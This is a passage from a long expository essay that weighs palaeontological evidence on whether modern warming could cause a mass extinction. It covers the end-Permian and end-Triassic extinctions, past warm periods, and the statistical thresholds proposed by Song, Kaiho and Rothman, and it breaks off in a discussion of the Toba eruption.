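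Carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuels causes warming, acidification and oxygen loss in the sea, as it would from any other source. Burning these fuels does not release chlorine and bromine on the scale of the Siberian eruptions, and emissions of ozone-depleting substances peaked in 1988. Coal also gives off mercury and sulphur, but Halstead notes that sulphur emissions have fallen since 1980 and that mercury emissions are now low in rich countries. The marine extinction is therefore the closer parallel to the present, at least in the kinds of environmental change involved.

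### A test of heat and oxygen loss

Penn, Deutsch and colleagues (2018), in *Temperature-dependent hypoxia explains biogeography and severity of end-Permian marine mass extinction*, tested whether heat and oxygen loss together could account for the marine losses. They used a measure called the Metabolic Index, which compares the oxygen that water can supply to an animal with the oxygen that the animal needs at rest:

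Φ = A × pO₂ ÷ exp[−(E/k)(1/T − 1/T₀)]

Here pO₂ is the pressure of oxygen in the water, T is its temperature in kelvin, T₀ is a reference temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. A and E differ between species. A measures tolerance of low oxygen, and E measures how steeply the need for oxygen rises with temperature. At Φ = 1 an animal has just enough oxygen to stay alive at rest. An animal that also feeds, breeds and defends itself needs about 1.5 to 7 times as much energy, so a species can persist only where Φ is correspondingly higher. For an animal with the average E in their data, 0.4 electronvolts, warming the water from 15 to 25 °C raises the oxygen it needs by about 70%.

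The team then simulated the Permian climate and ocean. They added greenhouse gases until the tropical sea was as warm as fossil chemistry implies, a rise of about 11 °C near the surface. The ocean lost 76% of its oxygen, and the share of the seafloor with almost no oxygen grew from about 0.1% to about 40%. To see how this would affect animals, they measured A and E in 61 living species, including fish, crustaceans and molluscs, and used the results to define a range of hypothetical species. They placed each one wherever the Permian ocean could support it. After the warming, a species with average traits had lost more than 90% of its habitat.

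The simulation also predicted heavier losses at high latitudes than in the tropics. Tropical animals already lived in warm water with little oxygen, so some could cope when those conditions spread, but animals from colder seas had no suitable habitat left. Fossils show the same pattern, and Penn and colleagues calculate that heat and oxygen loss can explain more than half of the regional losses.

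The match with latitude is good evidence, because the team set the model's temperature from geochemistry, not from the pattern of extinction. The figure of one half is less certain, since nobody knows how much habitat a species can lose before it dies out. There is also some dispute about the fossil pattern. Wignall and Bond cite another analysis that found only weak evidence of heavier losses at temperate latitudes. They add that the northern losses were mostly among animals of the seafloor, where oxygen loss was also most intense. The living species in the sample may also differ from Permian ones in ways that affect the result.

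Penn and colleagues compared a settled climate before the warming with a settled climate after it, so their test has little to do with speed. Their result implies that warming and oxygen loss of that size could kill most marine species even if neither happened especially fast. An account of the work on TheScienceBreaker estimates that unchecked emissions would cause a third to a half of the end-Permian warming by 2300. The 2.7 °C projected for 2100 on current policies is about a quarter of the end-Permian warming.

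### Refuges and slow recovery on land

Land plants suffered most in the tropics, the reverse of what Penn's team found at sea. Xu and colleagues used plant fossils from around the world to calculate that 86% of species died out at low and middle latitudes, compared with 66% at high latitudes. Around the Tethys Ocean, which lay east of the joined continents, forests up to 50 metres tall gave way in most places to ground cover between 5 centimetres and 2 metres high. Xu's team estimates that total plant growth on land fell by about 70%.

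The loss of plants may explain why the heat lasted so long. In a process called weathering, carbon dioxide dissolved in rainwater reacts with rock, and rivers carry the products to the sea, where the carbon ends up in limestone. Weathering should have brought the temperature back down within about 100,000 years of the eruptions, but the heat continued for about five million. Plants speed up weathering and also lock away carbon when their remains turn to peat and coal. When Xu and colleagues included the plant loss in a model of the carbon cycle, the equator stayed at up to 33–34 °C for five million years. Without that loss, the modelled climate began to cool as soon as the eruptions stopped.

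Researchers infer that warming beyond some threshold can kill enough vegetation to prolong itself. The evidence that this mechanism exists is better than the evidence for how strong it is. Their climate model responds weakly to carbon dioxide, so it reproduces the observed heat only at about 7,000 parts per million, and estimates of how much plants speed up weathering vary widely.

Nowak, Schneebeli-Hermann and Kustatscher (2019), in *No mass extinction for land plants at the Permian–Triassic transition*, argue that the plant fossil record from the earliest Triassic is too sparse and biased to show that plants had a mass extinction. Their paper and that of Xu and colleagues conflict less than the titles suggest, because Xu and colleagues accept that upland plants may have escaped a catastrophe and place the worst damage in tropical and subtropical lowlands. A plant group could survive in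 the hills of Siberia while the tropical forests were gone.

*Refugium amidst ruins* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes fossils from one such refugium in Xinjiang, north-western China, where conifer forests and fern fields survived while marine life collapsed. Conifer trunks still stand upright with their roots in the ancient soil, so the wood did not wash in from elsewhere. After the extinction, 55% of the earlier kinds of spores and pollen were missing at the site, but Peng and colleagues found that only 39% of those, or about a fifth of the original total, had vanished for good. Animals moved in, and the area had a diverse ecosystem about 75,000 years after the extinction. The site lay at about 45° north, and its water supply had changed only moderately.

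Life in the tropics took far longer to recover. Guo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid riparian ecosystem recovery in low-latitudinal North China*, studied burrows, roots and bones from rocks that formed about 20° north of the equator. They date the return of complex riverside communities, including meat-eating vertebrates, to about two million years after the extinction. The first animals to return made burrows averaging about 2 mm wide, half the earlier size, and later burrows were nearly as large as before. Burrowing probably helped animals avoid the heat and drought. Some pioneer plants may have had a similar advantage. *CAM photosynthesis may have conferred an advantage during the Permian–Triassic mass extinction* links them to living quillworts, which can take in carbon dioxide at night.

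Full recovery was rapid only compared with earlier estimates of 8 to 12 million years. Even the new estimate is several times as long as humans have existed. Refuges made lineages more likely to survive, but large parts of the tropics went without large animals for longer than any society could wait.

### The end-Triassic extinction and geographic range

The end-Triassic extinction, 201 million years ago, followed a similar course, as eruptions formed the Central Atlantic large igneous province. *Earliest Jurassic plant assemblages from Sweden* describes heavy losses among bivalves, plankton and other marine life, and the near-disappearance of a family of seed plants, which survived for a time in Patagonia and Australia. Researchers agree that greenhouse gases acidified the sea, but they disagree on whether temperatures abruptly rose or fell.

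This extinction also limits how far one can generalise from the Permian, because warming evidently does not kill in the same way or in the same places each time. Raia and colleagues point out that the sea did not become fully anoxic, or empty of oxygen, until 200,000 to 250,000 years after the extinction, and that the losses were heavier in the tropics.

A wide geographic range usually protects a species, but Dunhill and Wills reported in 2015 that it gave land vertebrates no advantage at the end of the Triassic. This bears on the claim that humans are hard to wipe out because they live almost everywhere, and some commentators took it to mean that humanity's range would not protect it from climate change.

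The philosopher Henry Shevlin, in *Is human extinction a real risk of climate change?*, calls the finding extremely interesting but rejects that use of it. He finds it hard to imagine how climate change alone could kill everyone. Like Halstead, he points out that life was rich in much hotter periods, though he concedes that it had millions of years to adapt. He also objects to talk of extinction on ethical grounds, because it encourages people to think that action is pointless and because the word "all" in "we're all doomed" hides the fact that the poor will suffer most.

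Shevlin gives other reasons to expect survival, but he does not show that a wide geographic range would help. A wide range probably protects a species only if part of that range escapes the worst conditions. Widespread mammals tended to fare better at the end of the Cretaceous, so the Triassic result is not a general rule. Clothing, shelter and stored food also make humanity's range more valuable than a reptile's, provided that people in the less affected regions can still obtain them.

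### Warm periods without mass extinction

Several episodes of warming in the past 100 million years did not lead to mass extinction. The table lists the warm periods Halstead reviews and the temperatures he gives for them.

| Period | When | Degrees above pre-industrial | Known losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-Cretaceous | 90 million years ago | About 20 °C | No mass extinction, but some marine losses when parts of the ocean lost their oxygen |
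| PETM | 56 million years ago | About 17 °C at its peak (10–25 °C) | Many foraminifera of the deep seafloor; few species on land |
| Early Eocene | 50 million years ago | About 14 °C (10–18 °C) | No mass extinction |
| Middle Miocene | 16 million years ago | 6–7 °C | No major extinction |
| Middle Pliocene | 3 million years ago | 2.5–4 °C | No known plant extinctions |
| Last interglacial | 127,000 years ago | 0.5–1.5 °C | No known plant extinctions |

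The Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum (PETM) is the most useful of these episodes for the present dispute because it combined great heat with a large and fairly quick release of carbon. The world was already hot when it warmed by about another 5 °C over 3,000 to 20,000 years. By one estimate, the release was about 10 trillion tonnes of carbon, most of it within 50,000 years. Volcanic activity in the North Atlantic probably started the event. The sea at the equator passed 36 °C, and plankton called dinoflagellates declined massively in number and variety off Nigeria.

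Raia and colleagues estimate that 30–50% of the species of single-celled foraminifera living on the deep seafloor disappeared. Halstead understates these losses by writing that the only species known to have died out was a single-celled marine organism. Raia and colleagues rank the extinctions during the early warm spells of this era among the worst in the sea since the dinosaurs died out. Most other marine groups survived, so the losses were far smaller than those in the Permian.

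Extinction rates on land stayed modest during the PETM, and a 2011 review of plant fossils by Willis and MacDonald found little sign of large-scale extinction. The main effects were that plants and animals moved and new groups spread, including many of the ancestors of modern mammals. Many mammals became smaller, and early relatives of the horse shrank by about a third. A smaller body has more surface area for its weight, so it sheds heat more easily.

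The early Eocene is an example of prolonged heat more than of rapid warming. Temperatures stayed about 14 °C above the pre-industrial level for some six million years, with no large ice sheets at the poles, and life on land flourished. This is strong evidence that a very hot planet can be habitable. However, the plants and animals were already adapted to warmth, as they were in the late Cretaceous.

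Miocene species and habitats were more like today's. Carbon dioxide stood at about 400–600 parts per million, a range that includes today's level, and the Northern Hemisphere had no continental ice sheets. Reefs and warm-water plankton spread towards the poles, and most shell-building animals did well. In the Pliocene, when the world was about as warm as current policies may make it by 2100, rainforests in South-East Asia and West Africa became more diverse. But there are too few Pliocene fossils to tell whether plants with very small ranges died out.

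### The end of the last ice age

All of these warmings seem to have been slower than the present one, although rocks record short events poorly. The end of the last ice age offers a closer comparison because some regions warmed very quickly. The world warmed by 3.5–5.2 °C between 20,000 and 6,000 years ago. Ice cores suggest that Greenland warmed by more than 10 °C in 20 to 60 years, and the south-western United States may have warmed by 4 °C in less than a century. Willis and MacDonald found little evidence of plant extinctions even then, because most plants shifted their ranges.

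Many large mammals, however, died out. North America lost more than 30 genera, including mammoths, mastodons and its native horses. South America lost 80% of its mammal species heavier than 44 kg, and only two of Australia's 16 species of very large animals survived. Specialists are about evenly divided over whether hunting or the changing climate caused these losses.

Halstead is more than 90% confident that hunting was the main cause. The extinctions on each continent came around the time people arrived. The animals lost were the largest, which are the most rewarding to hunt, and many of the lost species had already survived a dozen or more similar climate swings. Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside humans, lost far fewer. A climatic explanation would also require warming in some places, cooling in others, and both drier and wetter weather to have had the same effect on very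 different animals.

Defenders of the climatic explanation reply that archaeologists have found few sites where people killed these animals, about 14 to 16 in North America. They add that some 20 genera of birds and a species of spruce also disappeared. The small number of kill sites is weak evidence against hunting, because very few carcasses fossilise. The loss of the birds and the spruce is harder to dismiss, but it does not explain why nearly all the giant animals died out.

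Halstead concludes that if climate change did not kill these animals, we have less reason to fear that future warming will make the world hostile to humans. But Raia and colleagues think that humans and climate acted together, each making the other more deadly. If so, the episode is the closest precedent for warming in a world where people already put wild species under heavy pressure.

### Pangaea and the past 180 million years

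Halstead infers from this history that climate change has not raised species loss since about 180 million years ago. By his figures, extinction events in the 80 million years from the middle Permian to the early Jurassic killed 15–20% of genera on average, and twelve of them killed more than 15%. In the 145 million years since the end of the Jurassic, the average has been about 5%, and only the end-Cretaceous event passed 15%. Volcanoes kept erupting during this later period, and about 135 million years ago they formed one of the largest igneous provinces, the Paraná–Etendeka, without any mass extinction.

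Wignall's book *The Worst of Times* (2015) argues that the planet could remove carbon dioxide much faster after the supercontinent Pangaea broke up. In the Permian and Triassic, Pangaea contained nearly all land and stretched from pole to pole. Much of its interior was too far from the sea to get much rain, so weathering removed carbon dioxide slowly. The death of so many plants at the end of the Permian slowed weathering further. One continent also has less coastline than several, which left fewer shallow seas where limestone could form. Plankton that build chalky shells, and carry carbon to the seafloor when they die, appeared only in the late Triassic.

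This plausibly explains why the Permian and Triassic heat became so extreme and lasted so long, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the first pulse of extinction. Weathering takes tens of thousands of years or more to make a difference, while that pulse may have taken only 1,000 years in South China. For the same reason, the modern arrangement of continents offers little protection over the next few centuries. The explanation also does not cover the Ordovician and Devonian extinctions, which happened before Pangaea formed. Wignall suggests that a lack of forests made the planet fragile then, and Halstead says he has not looked into the question in much depth.

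The claim is too broad for marine life. Large parts of the ocean ran short of oxygen several times in the Jurassic and Cretaceous, during what geologists call ocean anoxic events. Raia and colleagues report that several of these events brought extreme rates of marine extinction, while life on land remained relatively resilient. The Toarcian event, one of the best known, occurred about 183 million years ago, just before Halstead's period begins, but others fall within it. These events can be consistent with his figures, because extinction rates can rise sharply without 15% of all genera dying out. It is safer to conclude that warming has caused no mass extinction since Pangaea broke up, although it has caused serious losses at sea.

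Cooling did damage on land too. About 34 million years ago, as ice sheets grew in Antarctica, Europe lost many mammals and crocodilians in a long turnover that palaeontologists call the Grande Coupure. The same cooling had little detectable effect on mammal diversity in North America. A global average can hide a severe regional extinction, and people, like other animals, depend on conditions in the region where they live.

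### Barriers that past species did not face

Halstead grants the two main objections to his argument. Past warming was mostly much slower than today's, with the PETM averaging about 0.05 °C per century. The older warm periods also had different ecosystems, since many modern species appeared only in the last 23 million years. The end of the ice age partly answers the first objection, because some regions warmed quickly, and the Miocene partly answers the second, because its plants and animals were more like today's. But no known episode combined modern species with rapid warming of the whole planet from a climate as warm as today's. Halstead also allows a small chance that some unknown factor behind the Pangaean extinctions still applies.

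Habitat fragmentation also makes the comparison less reassuring. Plants survived the end of the ice age mainly by spreading into new areas as the old ones became unsuitable. Today farmland, roads and cities divide many habitats, so a tree species whose seeds travel only a short distance each generation may be blocked by a wheat field where it could once have spread through forest. Hunting, fishing and land clearing have also left many populations smaller, with less genetic variety to help them adapt.

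For these reasons, Raia and colleagues warn that the risk of extinction on land may exceed that in any past warming. They expect losses at sea comparable to those in the most extreme past warmings. They acknowledge that present warming is smaller than in the Permian or the PETM, and that oxygen loss in the ocean is so far less widespread. They base their warning about the land on the combination of rapid warming and human pressure, which has no full precedent in the fossil record. The warning is therefore partly a judgement, as is the opposite view that species will move as they did before.

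Habitat fragmentation hinders humans much less than other species, because people can cross farmland. Early hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct close relatives, also lived in Africa during the Pliocene, when the world was 2.5–4 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times. Halstead finds this somewhat reassuring, since those hominins were few and had far less technology than people today. But he acknowledges that they hunted and gathered their food, which limits the comparison with societies that depend on farming.

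## Statistical thresholds for mass extinction and how today's warming compares

Some past warmings killed most species and others killed few, so selected examples can support either side of the dispute, and a fairer test includes them all. In 2021 the palaeontologist Haijun Song and his colleagues compared marine extinctions with temperature over the past 450 million years. They concluded that an extinction on the scale of the Big Five probably requires a temperature change of more than 5.2 °C, at a rate of more than 10 °C per million years.

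### How Song's team arrived at 5.2 °C

The team divided the period from 450 to 15 million years ago into 45 time bins averaging 9.7 million years. They calculated extinction rates from 850,840 records of 37,134 marine animal genera in the Paleobiology Database, a shared catalogue of fossil finds. Their formula allowed for genera that lived through a bin without leaving any known fossils in it.

The team estimated past temperatures mainly from the ratio of heavy to light oxygen in fossil shells and conodont teeth, which depends on the water's temperature when the animal grew. For some later periods, they also used fatty molecules left by microbes. Almost all the samples came from tropical and subtropical surface waters. In each time bin, they found the largest warming or cooling and divided its size by its duration to get a rate.

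Bins with larger temperature changes tended to have more extinction. The rank correlation was 0.63 for the size of the change and 0.57 for its rate, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means both measures put the bins in the same order. Without the Big Five, the correlations fell to 0.54 and 0.42 but remained statistically significant. This strengthens the warning from the fossil record, because the link does not depend on the Big Five alone. However, a correlation of 0.63 leaves more than half of the variation in extinction unexplained.

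The thresholds come from the size and rate of temperature change during the Big Five mass extinctions. The smallest changes were the coolings in the Late Devonian and at the end of the Cretaceous, both about 5.2 °C. All five changes were faster than 10 °C per million years. None of the lesser extinctions came with a change larger than 5.2 °C, and the PETM was the only other event with warming faster than 10 °C per million years.

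Song and his colleagues used this result to predict that warming of 5.2 °C above the pre-industrial level, at the present rate, would probably cause a mass extinction comparable to the Big Five, even without hunting, habitat loss or other human pressures. With very heavy use of fossil fuels, the world would reach that level around 2100.

### What the reviewers doubted

In the journal's published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer, Carl Reddin, praised the work but questioned whether the threshold has any ecological meaning. He suggested that the Big Five may simply be the upper end of a continuum. He also expected lesser extinctions to harm people badly, and asked the team to consider lower thresholds. The team agreed to describe its figures as thresholds for extinctions "on a par with the Big Five", but published no lower thresholds.

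Reddin's doubt seems justified. A cutoff can separate the five largest events from the rest whether extinction rises steadily with temperature or jumps at a certain point. Evidence for a jump would be a sudden steepening near 5.2 °C, which the team's correlations do not test for. The link they found among the smaller events fits a gradual rise at least as well as a jump.

A second reviewer pointed out that the temperatures for most bins came from one or two published studies, often of a single region. The team replied that few studies were both well dated and detailed enough. They later added more sites where possible, including four for the end-Permian and five for the Toarcian. The results were similar where they could compare two regions or two methods.

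The climate scientist Jessica Tierney, who reviewed a later draft, persuaded them to calculate the uncertainty in every temperature and date. She also asked whether their figure for the end of the Cretaceous represented the impact winter or a slower cooling before it. They said it combined the two. Combining them is a weakness because that event is one of the two that set the 5.2 °C threshold, and most simulations of the impact winter give global cooling of 14 °C or more.

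### Kaiho's shorter list of crises

Kaiho (2022), in *Relationship between extinction magnitude and climate change*, objects to the work of Song's team because a 10-million-year bin can contain an extinction and an unrelated temperature change. Song's team had checked the timing and found that all of the Big Five and five of six smaller extinctions occurred during the largest temperature change in their bin. The objection therefore applies most to the many bins without a recognised extinction event.

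Kaiho used only crises for which the same rocks record both the extinction and an abrupt temperature change. The Big Five and the end-Guadalupian crisis, about 260 million years ago, qualified, and he added the losses since 1850 as a seventh case. He used three published sets of genus-loss estimates for the sea and tetrapods for the land. He then used a climate model to convert sea-surface temperature changes into changes for the whole globe and for the land, which warms and cools more than the sea. In the table, plus signs mean warming and minus signs mean cooling.

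| Crisis | Sea-surface change, Song's team | Sea-surface change, Kaiho | Marine genera lost, Kaiho | Tetrapod genera lost, Kaiho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-Ordovician | −8.4 °C | +7 °C | 40–46% | No tetrapods yet |
| Late Devonian (first pulse) | −5.2 °C | −5 °C | 18–35% | Too few to count |
| End-Guadalupian | Not one of the Big Five | +4 °C | 5% | 31% |
| End-Permian | More than +10 °C | +10 °C | 56–62% | 89% |
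| End-Triassic | +7.4 °C | −6 °C | 43% | 41% |
| Cretaceous–Paleogene | −5.2 °C | −7 °C | 39–40% | 39% |

Kaiho's correlations between temperature change and the loss of genera are much higher, at 0.92–0.95 for the sea and 0.95 for the land. But they are based on seven cases at sea and five on land. He also chose the cases because they were crises, which leaves out abrupt warmings that caused little extinction. He mentions two of these, the PETM and a warming about 94 million years ago, and suggests that their extinctions were mild because the volcanoes erupted under the sea. Such eruptions cannot put sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, so they cause no sudden cold spells before the warming.

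That explanation weakens the case for treating temperature as the cause. Bigger eruptions release more carbon dioxide, sulphur and ozone-destroying gases. Kaiho acknowledges that extinction would therefore rise with warming even if darkness, acid rain or ozone loss caused most of the deaths. Burning fossil fuels doesn't cause the cold spells that eruptions do, so the same warming might do less damage today.

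The table also shows that Kaiho disagrees with Song's team about whether the world warmed or cooled in two of the five mass extinctions. Payne, Al Aswad and colleagues (2023), in *Selectivity of mass extinctions*, agree with Song's team on both, linking the end-Triassic extinction to warming and the end-Ordovician to cooling. Kaiho and Song's team differ partly over which temperature change to count. At the end of the Triassic, Kaiho finds a short cooling followed by a long warming, and attributes the deaths to the cooling.

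Kaiho concludes that a major marine extinction requires about 9 °C of global warming, and that even the worst emissions scenario will not reach that level before 2500. He points out that Song's 5.2 °C threshold is for sea-surface warming and corresponds to about 7 °C globally, so Song's team should not have compared it directly with global warming since pre-industrial times. This correction moves the threshold well beyond any current projection for 2100.

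The figure of 9 °C is less certain. If Payne and colleagues are right about the direction of the changes, the warmings to compare are the end-Guadalupian, at about 6 °C globally, and the end-Triassic, at about 10 °C by Kaiho's conversion. Only the second caused a marine mass extinction, so a threshold, if there is one, could lie anywhere between them. The date is also doubtful, because in 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, gave a range of 6.6 to 14.1 °C for 2300 in its highest-emissions scenario.

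Kaiho's results for the land are less reassuring than his forecast. The end-Guadalupian warming, which reached about 9 °C on land, killed only 5% of marine genera but 31% of tetrapod genera. He also warns that temperature alone is a poor guide to future extinctions, because the causes of today's losses differ from those of the past.

Both analyses treat the Earth as about equally vulnerable throughout. Simulations suggest that marine animals were at greater risk from warming when the air held less than about 40% of today's oxygen, as it probably did in the early part of the record. *Transitions between persistent climate–carbon regimes coincide with elevated Phanerozoic biosphere vulnerability* proposes that crises depend on the state of the climate and carbon cycle as well as the size of the shock. If so, no single warming threshold would apply to every period.

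### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

Today's warming seems far worse when compared with the rate threshold than with the size threshold. The rate threshold of 10 °C per million years equals 0.001 °C per century. The present pace is roughly 2.5 °C per century, about 2,500 times as fast.

But warming faster than the threshold rate is not enough to cause a mass extinction. During the PETM, the world warmed by an average of 0.05 °C per century, 50 times the threshold rate, without a mass extinction. At the end of the last ice age, it warmed by 3.5–5.2 °C over 14,000 years, or 25 to 37 times the threshold rate, and no marine mass extinction followed.

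The main problem is that a measured rate depends on the length of the interval measured, because a long interval averages fast bursts with the pauses and reversals between them. Suppose the sea warmed by 5 °C in 1,000 years, a rate of 0.5 °C per century, and then stayed warm. If geologists can only date rock layers 100,000 years apart, they will spread the 5 °C over the whole interval and calculate 0.005 °C per century, a hundredth of the true rate. If the sea cooled again before the second layer formed, they may see no warming at all.

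Reddin's team confirmed that finer measurements showed faster changes in their own data. The temperature changes they used lasted between 50,000 and 6.5 million years. They acknowledge that geologists cannot easily determine how fast the climate changed over decades or centuries during a mass extinction. Parts of the end-Permian warming may have been as fast as today's, or much slower. The ratio of 2,500 compares a rate measured over decades with one measured over hundreds of thousands of years, so it is not evidence that today's warming is 2,500 times as dangerous.

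Past and present warming rates should be compared over the same length of time. Current policies point to about 2.7 °C of global warming by 2100, which is about 1.9 °C at the surface of tropical seas by Kaiho's conversion. If that warming lasted, its average rate over 50,000 years, the shortest interval in the team's data, would be nearly 40 °C per million years. That is about four times the rate threshold, but the warming itself is well under half the 5.2 °C magnitude threshold. On these measures, today's warming is more like the PETM than any of the Big Five extinctions.

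This comparison has limits as well, because animals and plants experience the actual speed of warming, not an average over 50,000 years. The very fast warmings at the end of the ice age do not solve this problem, because they were regional.

### Rothman's carbon threshold

Geologists can also compare events by how much carbon entered the sea. *Thresholds of catastrophe in the Earth system* (Rothman, 2017) proposes a limit on the rate of carbon release for slow events and a limit on the total for fast ones. Using two limits avoids directly comparing carbon released over a century with carbon released over a million years.

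Daniel Rothman, a geophysicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compiled data on 31 disturbances of the carbon cycle from the past 542 million years. Living things take up light carbon atoms more readily than heavy ones, so when extra carbon from their remains enters the sea as carbon dioxide, the limestone forming there contains a smaller share of heavy carbon. For nearly every event, Rothman recorded how far that share fell and how long the fall lasted, then calculated how much extra carbon would explain it.

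He also identified a natural limit on how much extra carbon decay can supply. Most dead organic matter decays and returns its carbon to the water and air, but a small part is buried in rock. Burial normally removes carbon equal to about 23% (plus or minus 7 percentage points) of the amount entering the system from outside. If burial stopped and all that matter decayed instead, the extra flow of carbon could not exceed about 23% of the normal input. A larger disturbance needs another source, such as a volcanic eruption. Four of the Big Five were above this limit, and nearly all the other events were below or close to it.

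For a flow that grows steadily from zero, the limit on the total is:

M = f × t ÷ 2T

Here M is the added carbon as a share of all the carbon in the sea, f is the peak extra flow as a share of the normal input, t is the duration, and T is the time the normal input takes to replace the sea's carbon, about 140,000 years. Over about 10,000 years or more, the sea can neutralise added carbon, largely by dissolving chalky sediment on the seabed, so the outcome depends on whether carbon arrives faster than the sea can respond. MIT's *Mathematics predicts sixth mass extinction* explains that in a much shorter event the total carbon added matters instead of the rate, because the sea has too little time to respond.

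Rothman found the limit for fast events by setting t at 10,000 years, where the two cases meet. With f at 0.23, M is 0.0082, or just under 1% of the sea's carbon. The modern sea holds about 38,000 billion tonnes of carbon, so the limit is about 310 billion tonnes.

By 2017 the sea had absorbed about 155 billion tonnes of carbon from human activities since 1850. In the lowest-emissions scenario Rothman considered, the average projection for 2100 was just below his limit, and in the highest it was 74% above. The journalist Fischetti reported that the world was on course for 400 billion tonnes. Kemp and colleagues warned that people could cross such a threshold this century.

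Rothman calls the existence of these thresholds a hypothesis, and his data give several reasons for caution. He assumed a rough uncertainty of 50% either way, so the limit could be anywhere from 155 to 465 billion tonnes. Carbon uptake by the sea had already reached the bottom of that range when he published.

The limit also separates mass extinctions from milder events less cleanly than the headline result suggests. Only four of the eight events clearly above it were mass extinctions. The end-Ordovician mass extinction had a peak flow of 0.42, but the PETM, which was not a mass extinction, reached 0.41. Rothman suggests that the carbon in the milder events may have come from methane frozen in the seabed. This carbon is so light that a much smaller amount would explain the same chemical change, which would bring all four milder events below the limit. The Late Devonian extinction was well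 below the limit, and Rothman accepts that mass extinctions can happen without a disruption of the carbon cycle.

Rothman reports that the overall pattern remains when he removes seven poorly dated events. But three of the seven are mass extinctions, which leaves only two, the end-Permian and the Cretaceous–Paleogene. An asteroid caused most of the damage in the Cretaceous–Paleogene extinction, so the carbon disturbance may have been more a result of the catastrophe than a cause. The duration of that disturbance is also uncertain, because the two sites Rothman averaged gave 8,500 and 44,000 years.

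Rothman expects any instability caused by crossing the limit to take about 10,000 years to peak, so crossing it would not mean a mass extinction in 2100. He says it is unknown how the instability would unfold. According to MIT News, he later built a simple model of the upper ocean to explore what happens beyond the limit. His work is a good reason to worry about the very long-term effects of carbon emissions, but it does not predict how many species will die or when.

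### A projection from the limits of living animals

Penn and Deutsch's *Avoiding ocean mass extinction from climate warming* (2022) assesses future extinction risk by estimating where animals can still get enough oxygen as the water warms, rather than by relying on a threshold from the past. Penn, Deutsch and their colleagues had already tested this approach on the end-Permian extinction. For the 2022 study, the pair used measurements of living animals to create ten groups of simulated species, according to Inside Climate News' *The Current Rate of Ocean Warming Could Bring the Greatest Extinction*.

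*Without deep emissions cuts, marine species face mass extinction* (Pardikar, 2022) describes a comparison of two emissions paths, which lead to about 1.9 °C and 4.9 °C of warming by 2100. On the high path, warming and oxygen loss alone would threaten about as many marine species within a century as all direct human pressures do now. The losses would eventually amount to a mass extinction comparable to those of the past, within 300 years according to Scientific American. Polar species would face the highest risk of extinction, while tropical waters would lose more of their local variety of species. Reversing the growth in emissions would cut the extinction risk by more than 70%.

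Climate change currently affects 45% of the marine species at risk of extinction but ranks fifth among the causes, after overfishing, transport, urban development and pollution, according to Princeton University's *Unchecked global emissions on track to initiate mass extinction of marine life*.

This projection is better evidence about the future than the statistical thresholds, because it includes a mechanism and uses living species. But warming on the high-emissions path is well above the top of Climate Action Tracker's range for current policies, which is 3.4 °C by 2100. The projected mass extinction is therefore a warning about what could happen on a very high emissions path, which the world is not now on. How far species can adapt is also uncertain. But the projection covers only heat and oxygen, so fishing and pollution would add to the losses.

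### Whether a sixth mass extinction has begun

Many biologists say a sixth mass extinction is already under way, mainly because of habitat loss and overexploitation. In 2011 the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky and his colleagues compared modern losses with the 75% loss of species that defines the Big Five mass extinctions. They found that losses so far were far smaller, but the pace could become comparable. If every threatened species died out within a century and losses continued at that rate, amphibians, birds and mammals would reach 75% species loss in about 240 to 540 years. If only the critically endangered species died out in the first century, it would take about 900 to 2,300 years.

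John Wiens and Kristen Saban challenged the idea of a sixth mass extinction in 2025. They argued that fewer than 0.1% of known species have died out in the past 500 years, and that forecasts of future losses also fall well short of the 75% threshold. They still regard the loss of species as a serious problem.

Other biologists consider such counts far too low, because conservation bodies have assessed most birds and mammals but only a small share of invertebrates. In 2022 Robert Cowie, Philippe Bouchet and Benoît Fontaine extrapolated from land snails and estimated that 7.5–13% of known species have disappeared since 1500. Their estimate is about a hundred times the recorded figure, mostly because it includes unrecorded extinctions.

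Even the higher estimate is far below 75%, so a sixth mass extinction has not happened. Whether one has begun depends on what happens to the species now at risk. Barnosky's dates assume that the losses continue, and conservation could prevent many of those losses. Climate change is so far a minor cause of recorded extinctions, so the present losses are weak evidence of what warming alone would do.

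### Species counts and human welfare

Song's and Kaiho's figures do not directly estimate the chance that people would die out, because the percentage of species lost in an extinction is an average risk and humans are not an average species. The thresholds also do not apply to pollinators or crops, on which people depend. Song's team left out insects and land vertebrates, and Kaiho left out insects and plants because good data on their losses are hard to obtain.

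A species count also gives every species the same weight, although people get most of their food from relatively few. Many species could disappear without affecting harvests, while the decline of one important food species could do great harm even if it survived. Cod off Newfoundland became so scarce that Canada closed the fishery in 1992 and about 30,000 people lost their work, but the species did not go extinct.

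## How human populations and societies fared in past climate shocks

Human history is more direct evidence of how climate shocks affect people than counts of extinct species are. Genes, bones and stone tools show whether the human species survived, while ruined cities and old texts show what happened to particular societies. The two kinds of evidence can lead to opposite conclusions, since most people can survive the fall of their state, and a species can survive even when many of its regional populations die out.

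### The Toba eruption

About 74,000 years ago, Mount Toba on the Indonesian island of Sumatra ejected 2,800 to 5,300 cubic kilometres of rock in 9 to 14 days. It was probably the largest eruption of the past 2.6 million years, about a thousand times the size of Pinatubo's in 1991. In 1998 the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose proposed that the eruption caused a volcanic winter that reduced humanity to a few thousand people, which would help explain why living humans differ so little genetically.

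The severity of a volcanic winter depends on how much sulphur reaches the stratosphere, and estimates for Toba range from 100 million to 9 billion tonnes. Ice cores suggest about 200 million tonnes, roughly one three-hundredth of the latest estimate for the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. Most other climate records are too coarse to show an effect that lasted only a few years.

In *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, Park, Lane and colleagues (2026) describe a sediment record from Lake Chala, on the border of Kenya and Tanzania, that is fine enough to show changes within a single year. Two thin layers form on the lake bed each year. In the cool dry season, wind and cold air stir the water and feed a bloom of algae called diatoms, which leaves a light layer. During the rest of the year, a dark layer of mud and other organic matter forms.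 The team found volcanic glass from Toba in a band 0.3 millimetres thick. Just above it lies a thick light layer, the first after some 260 years with hardly any, and then a faint dark one. They infer a cool, windy dry season followed by weak rains. The pattern eased within about 18 months.

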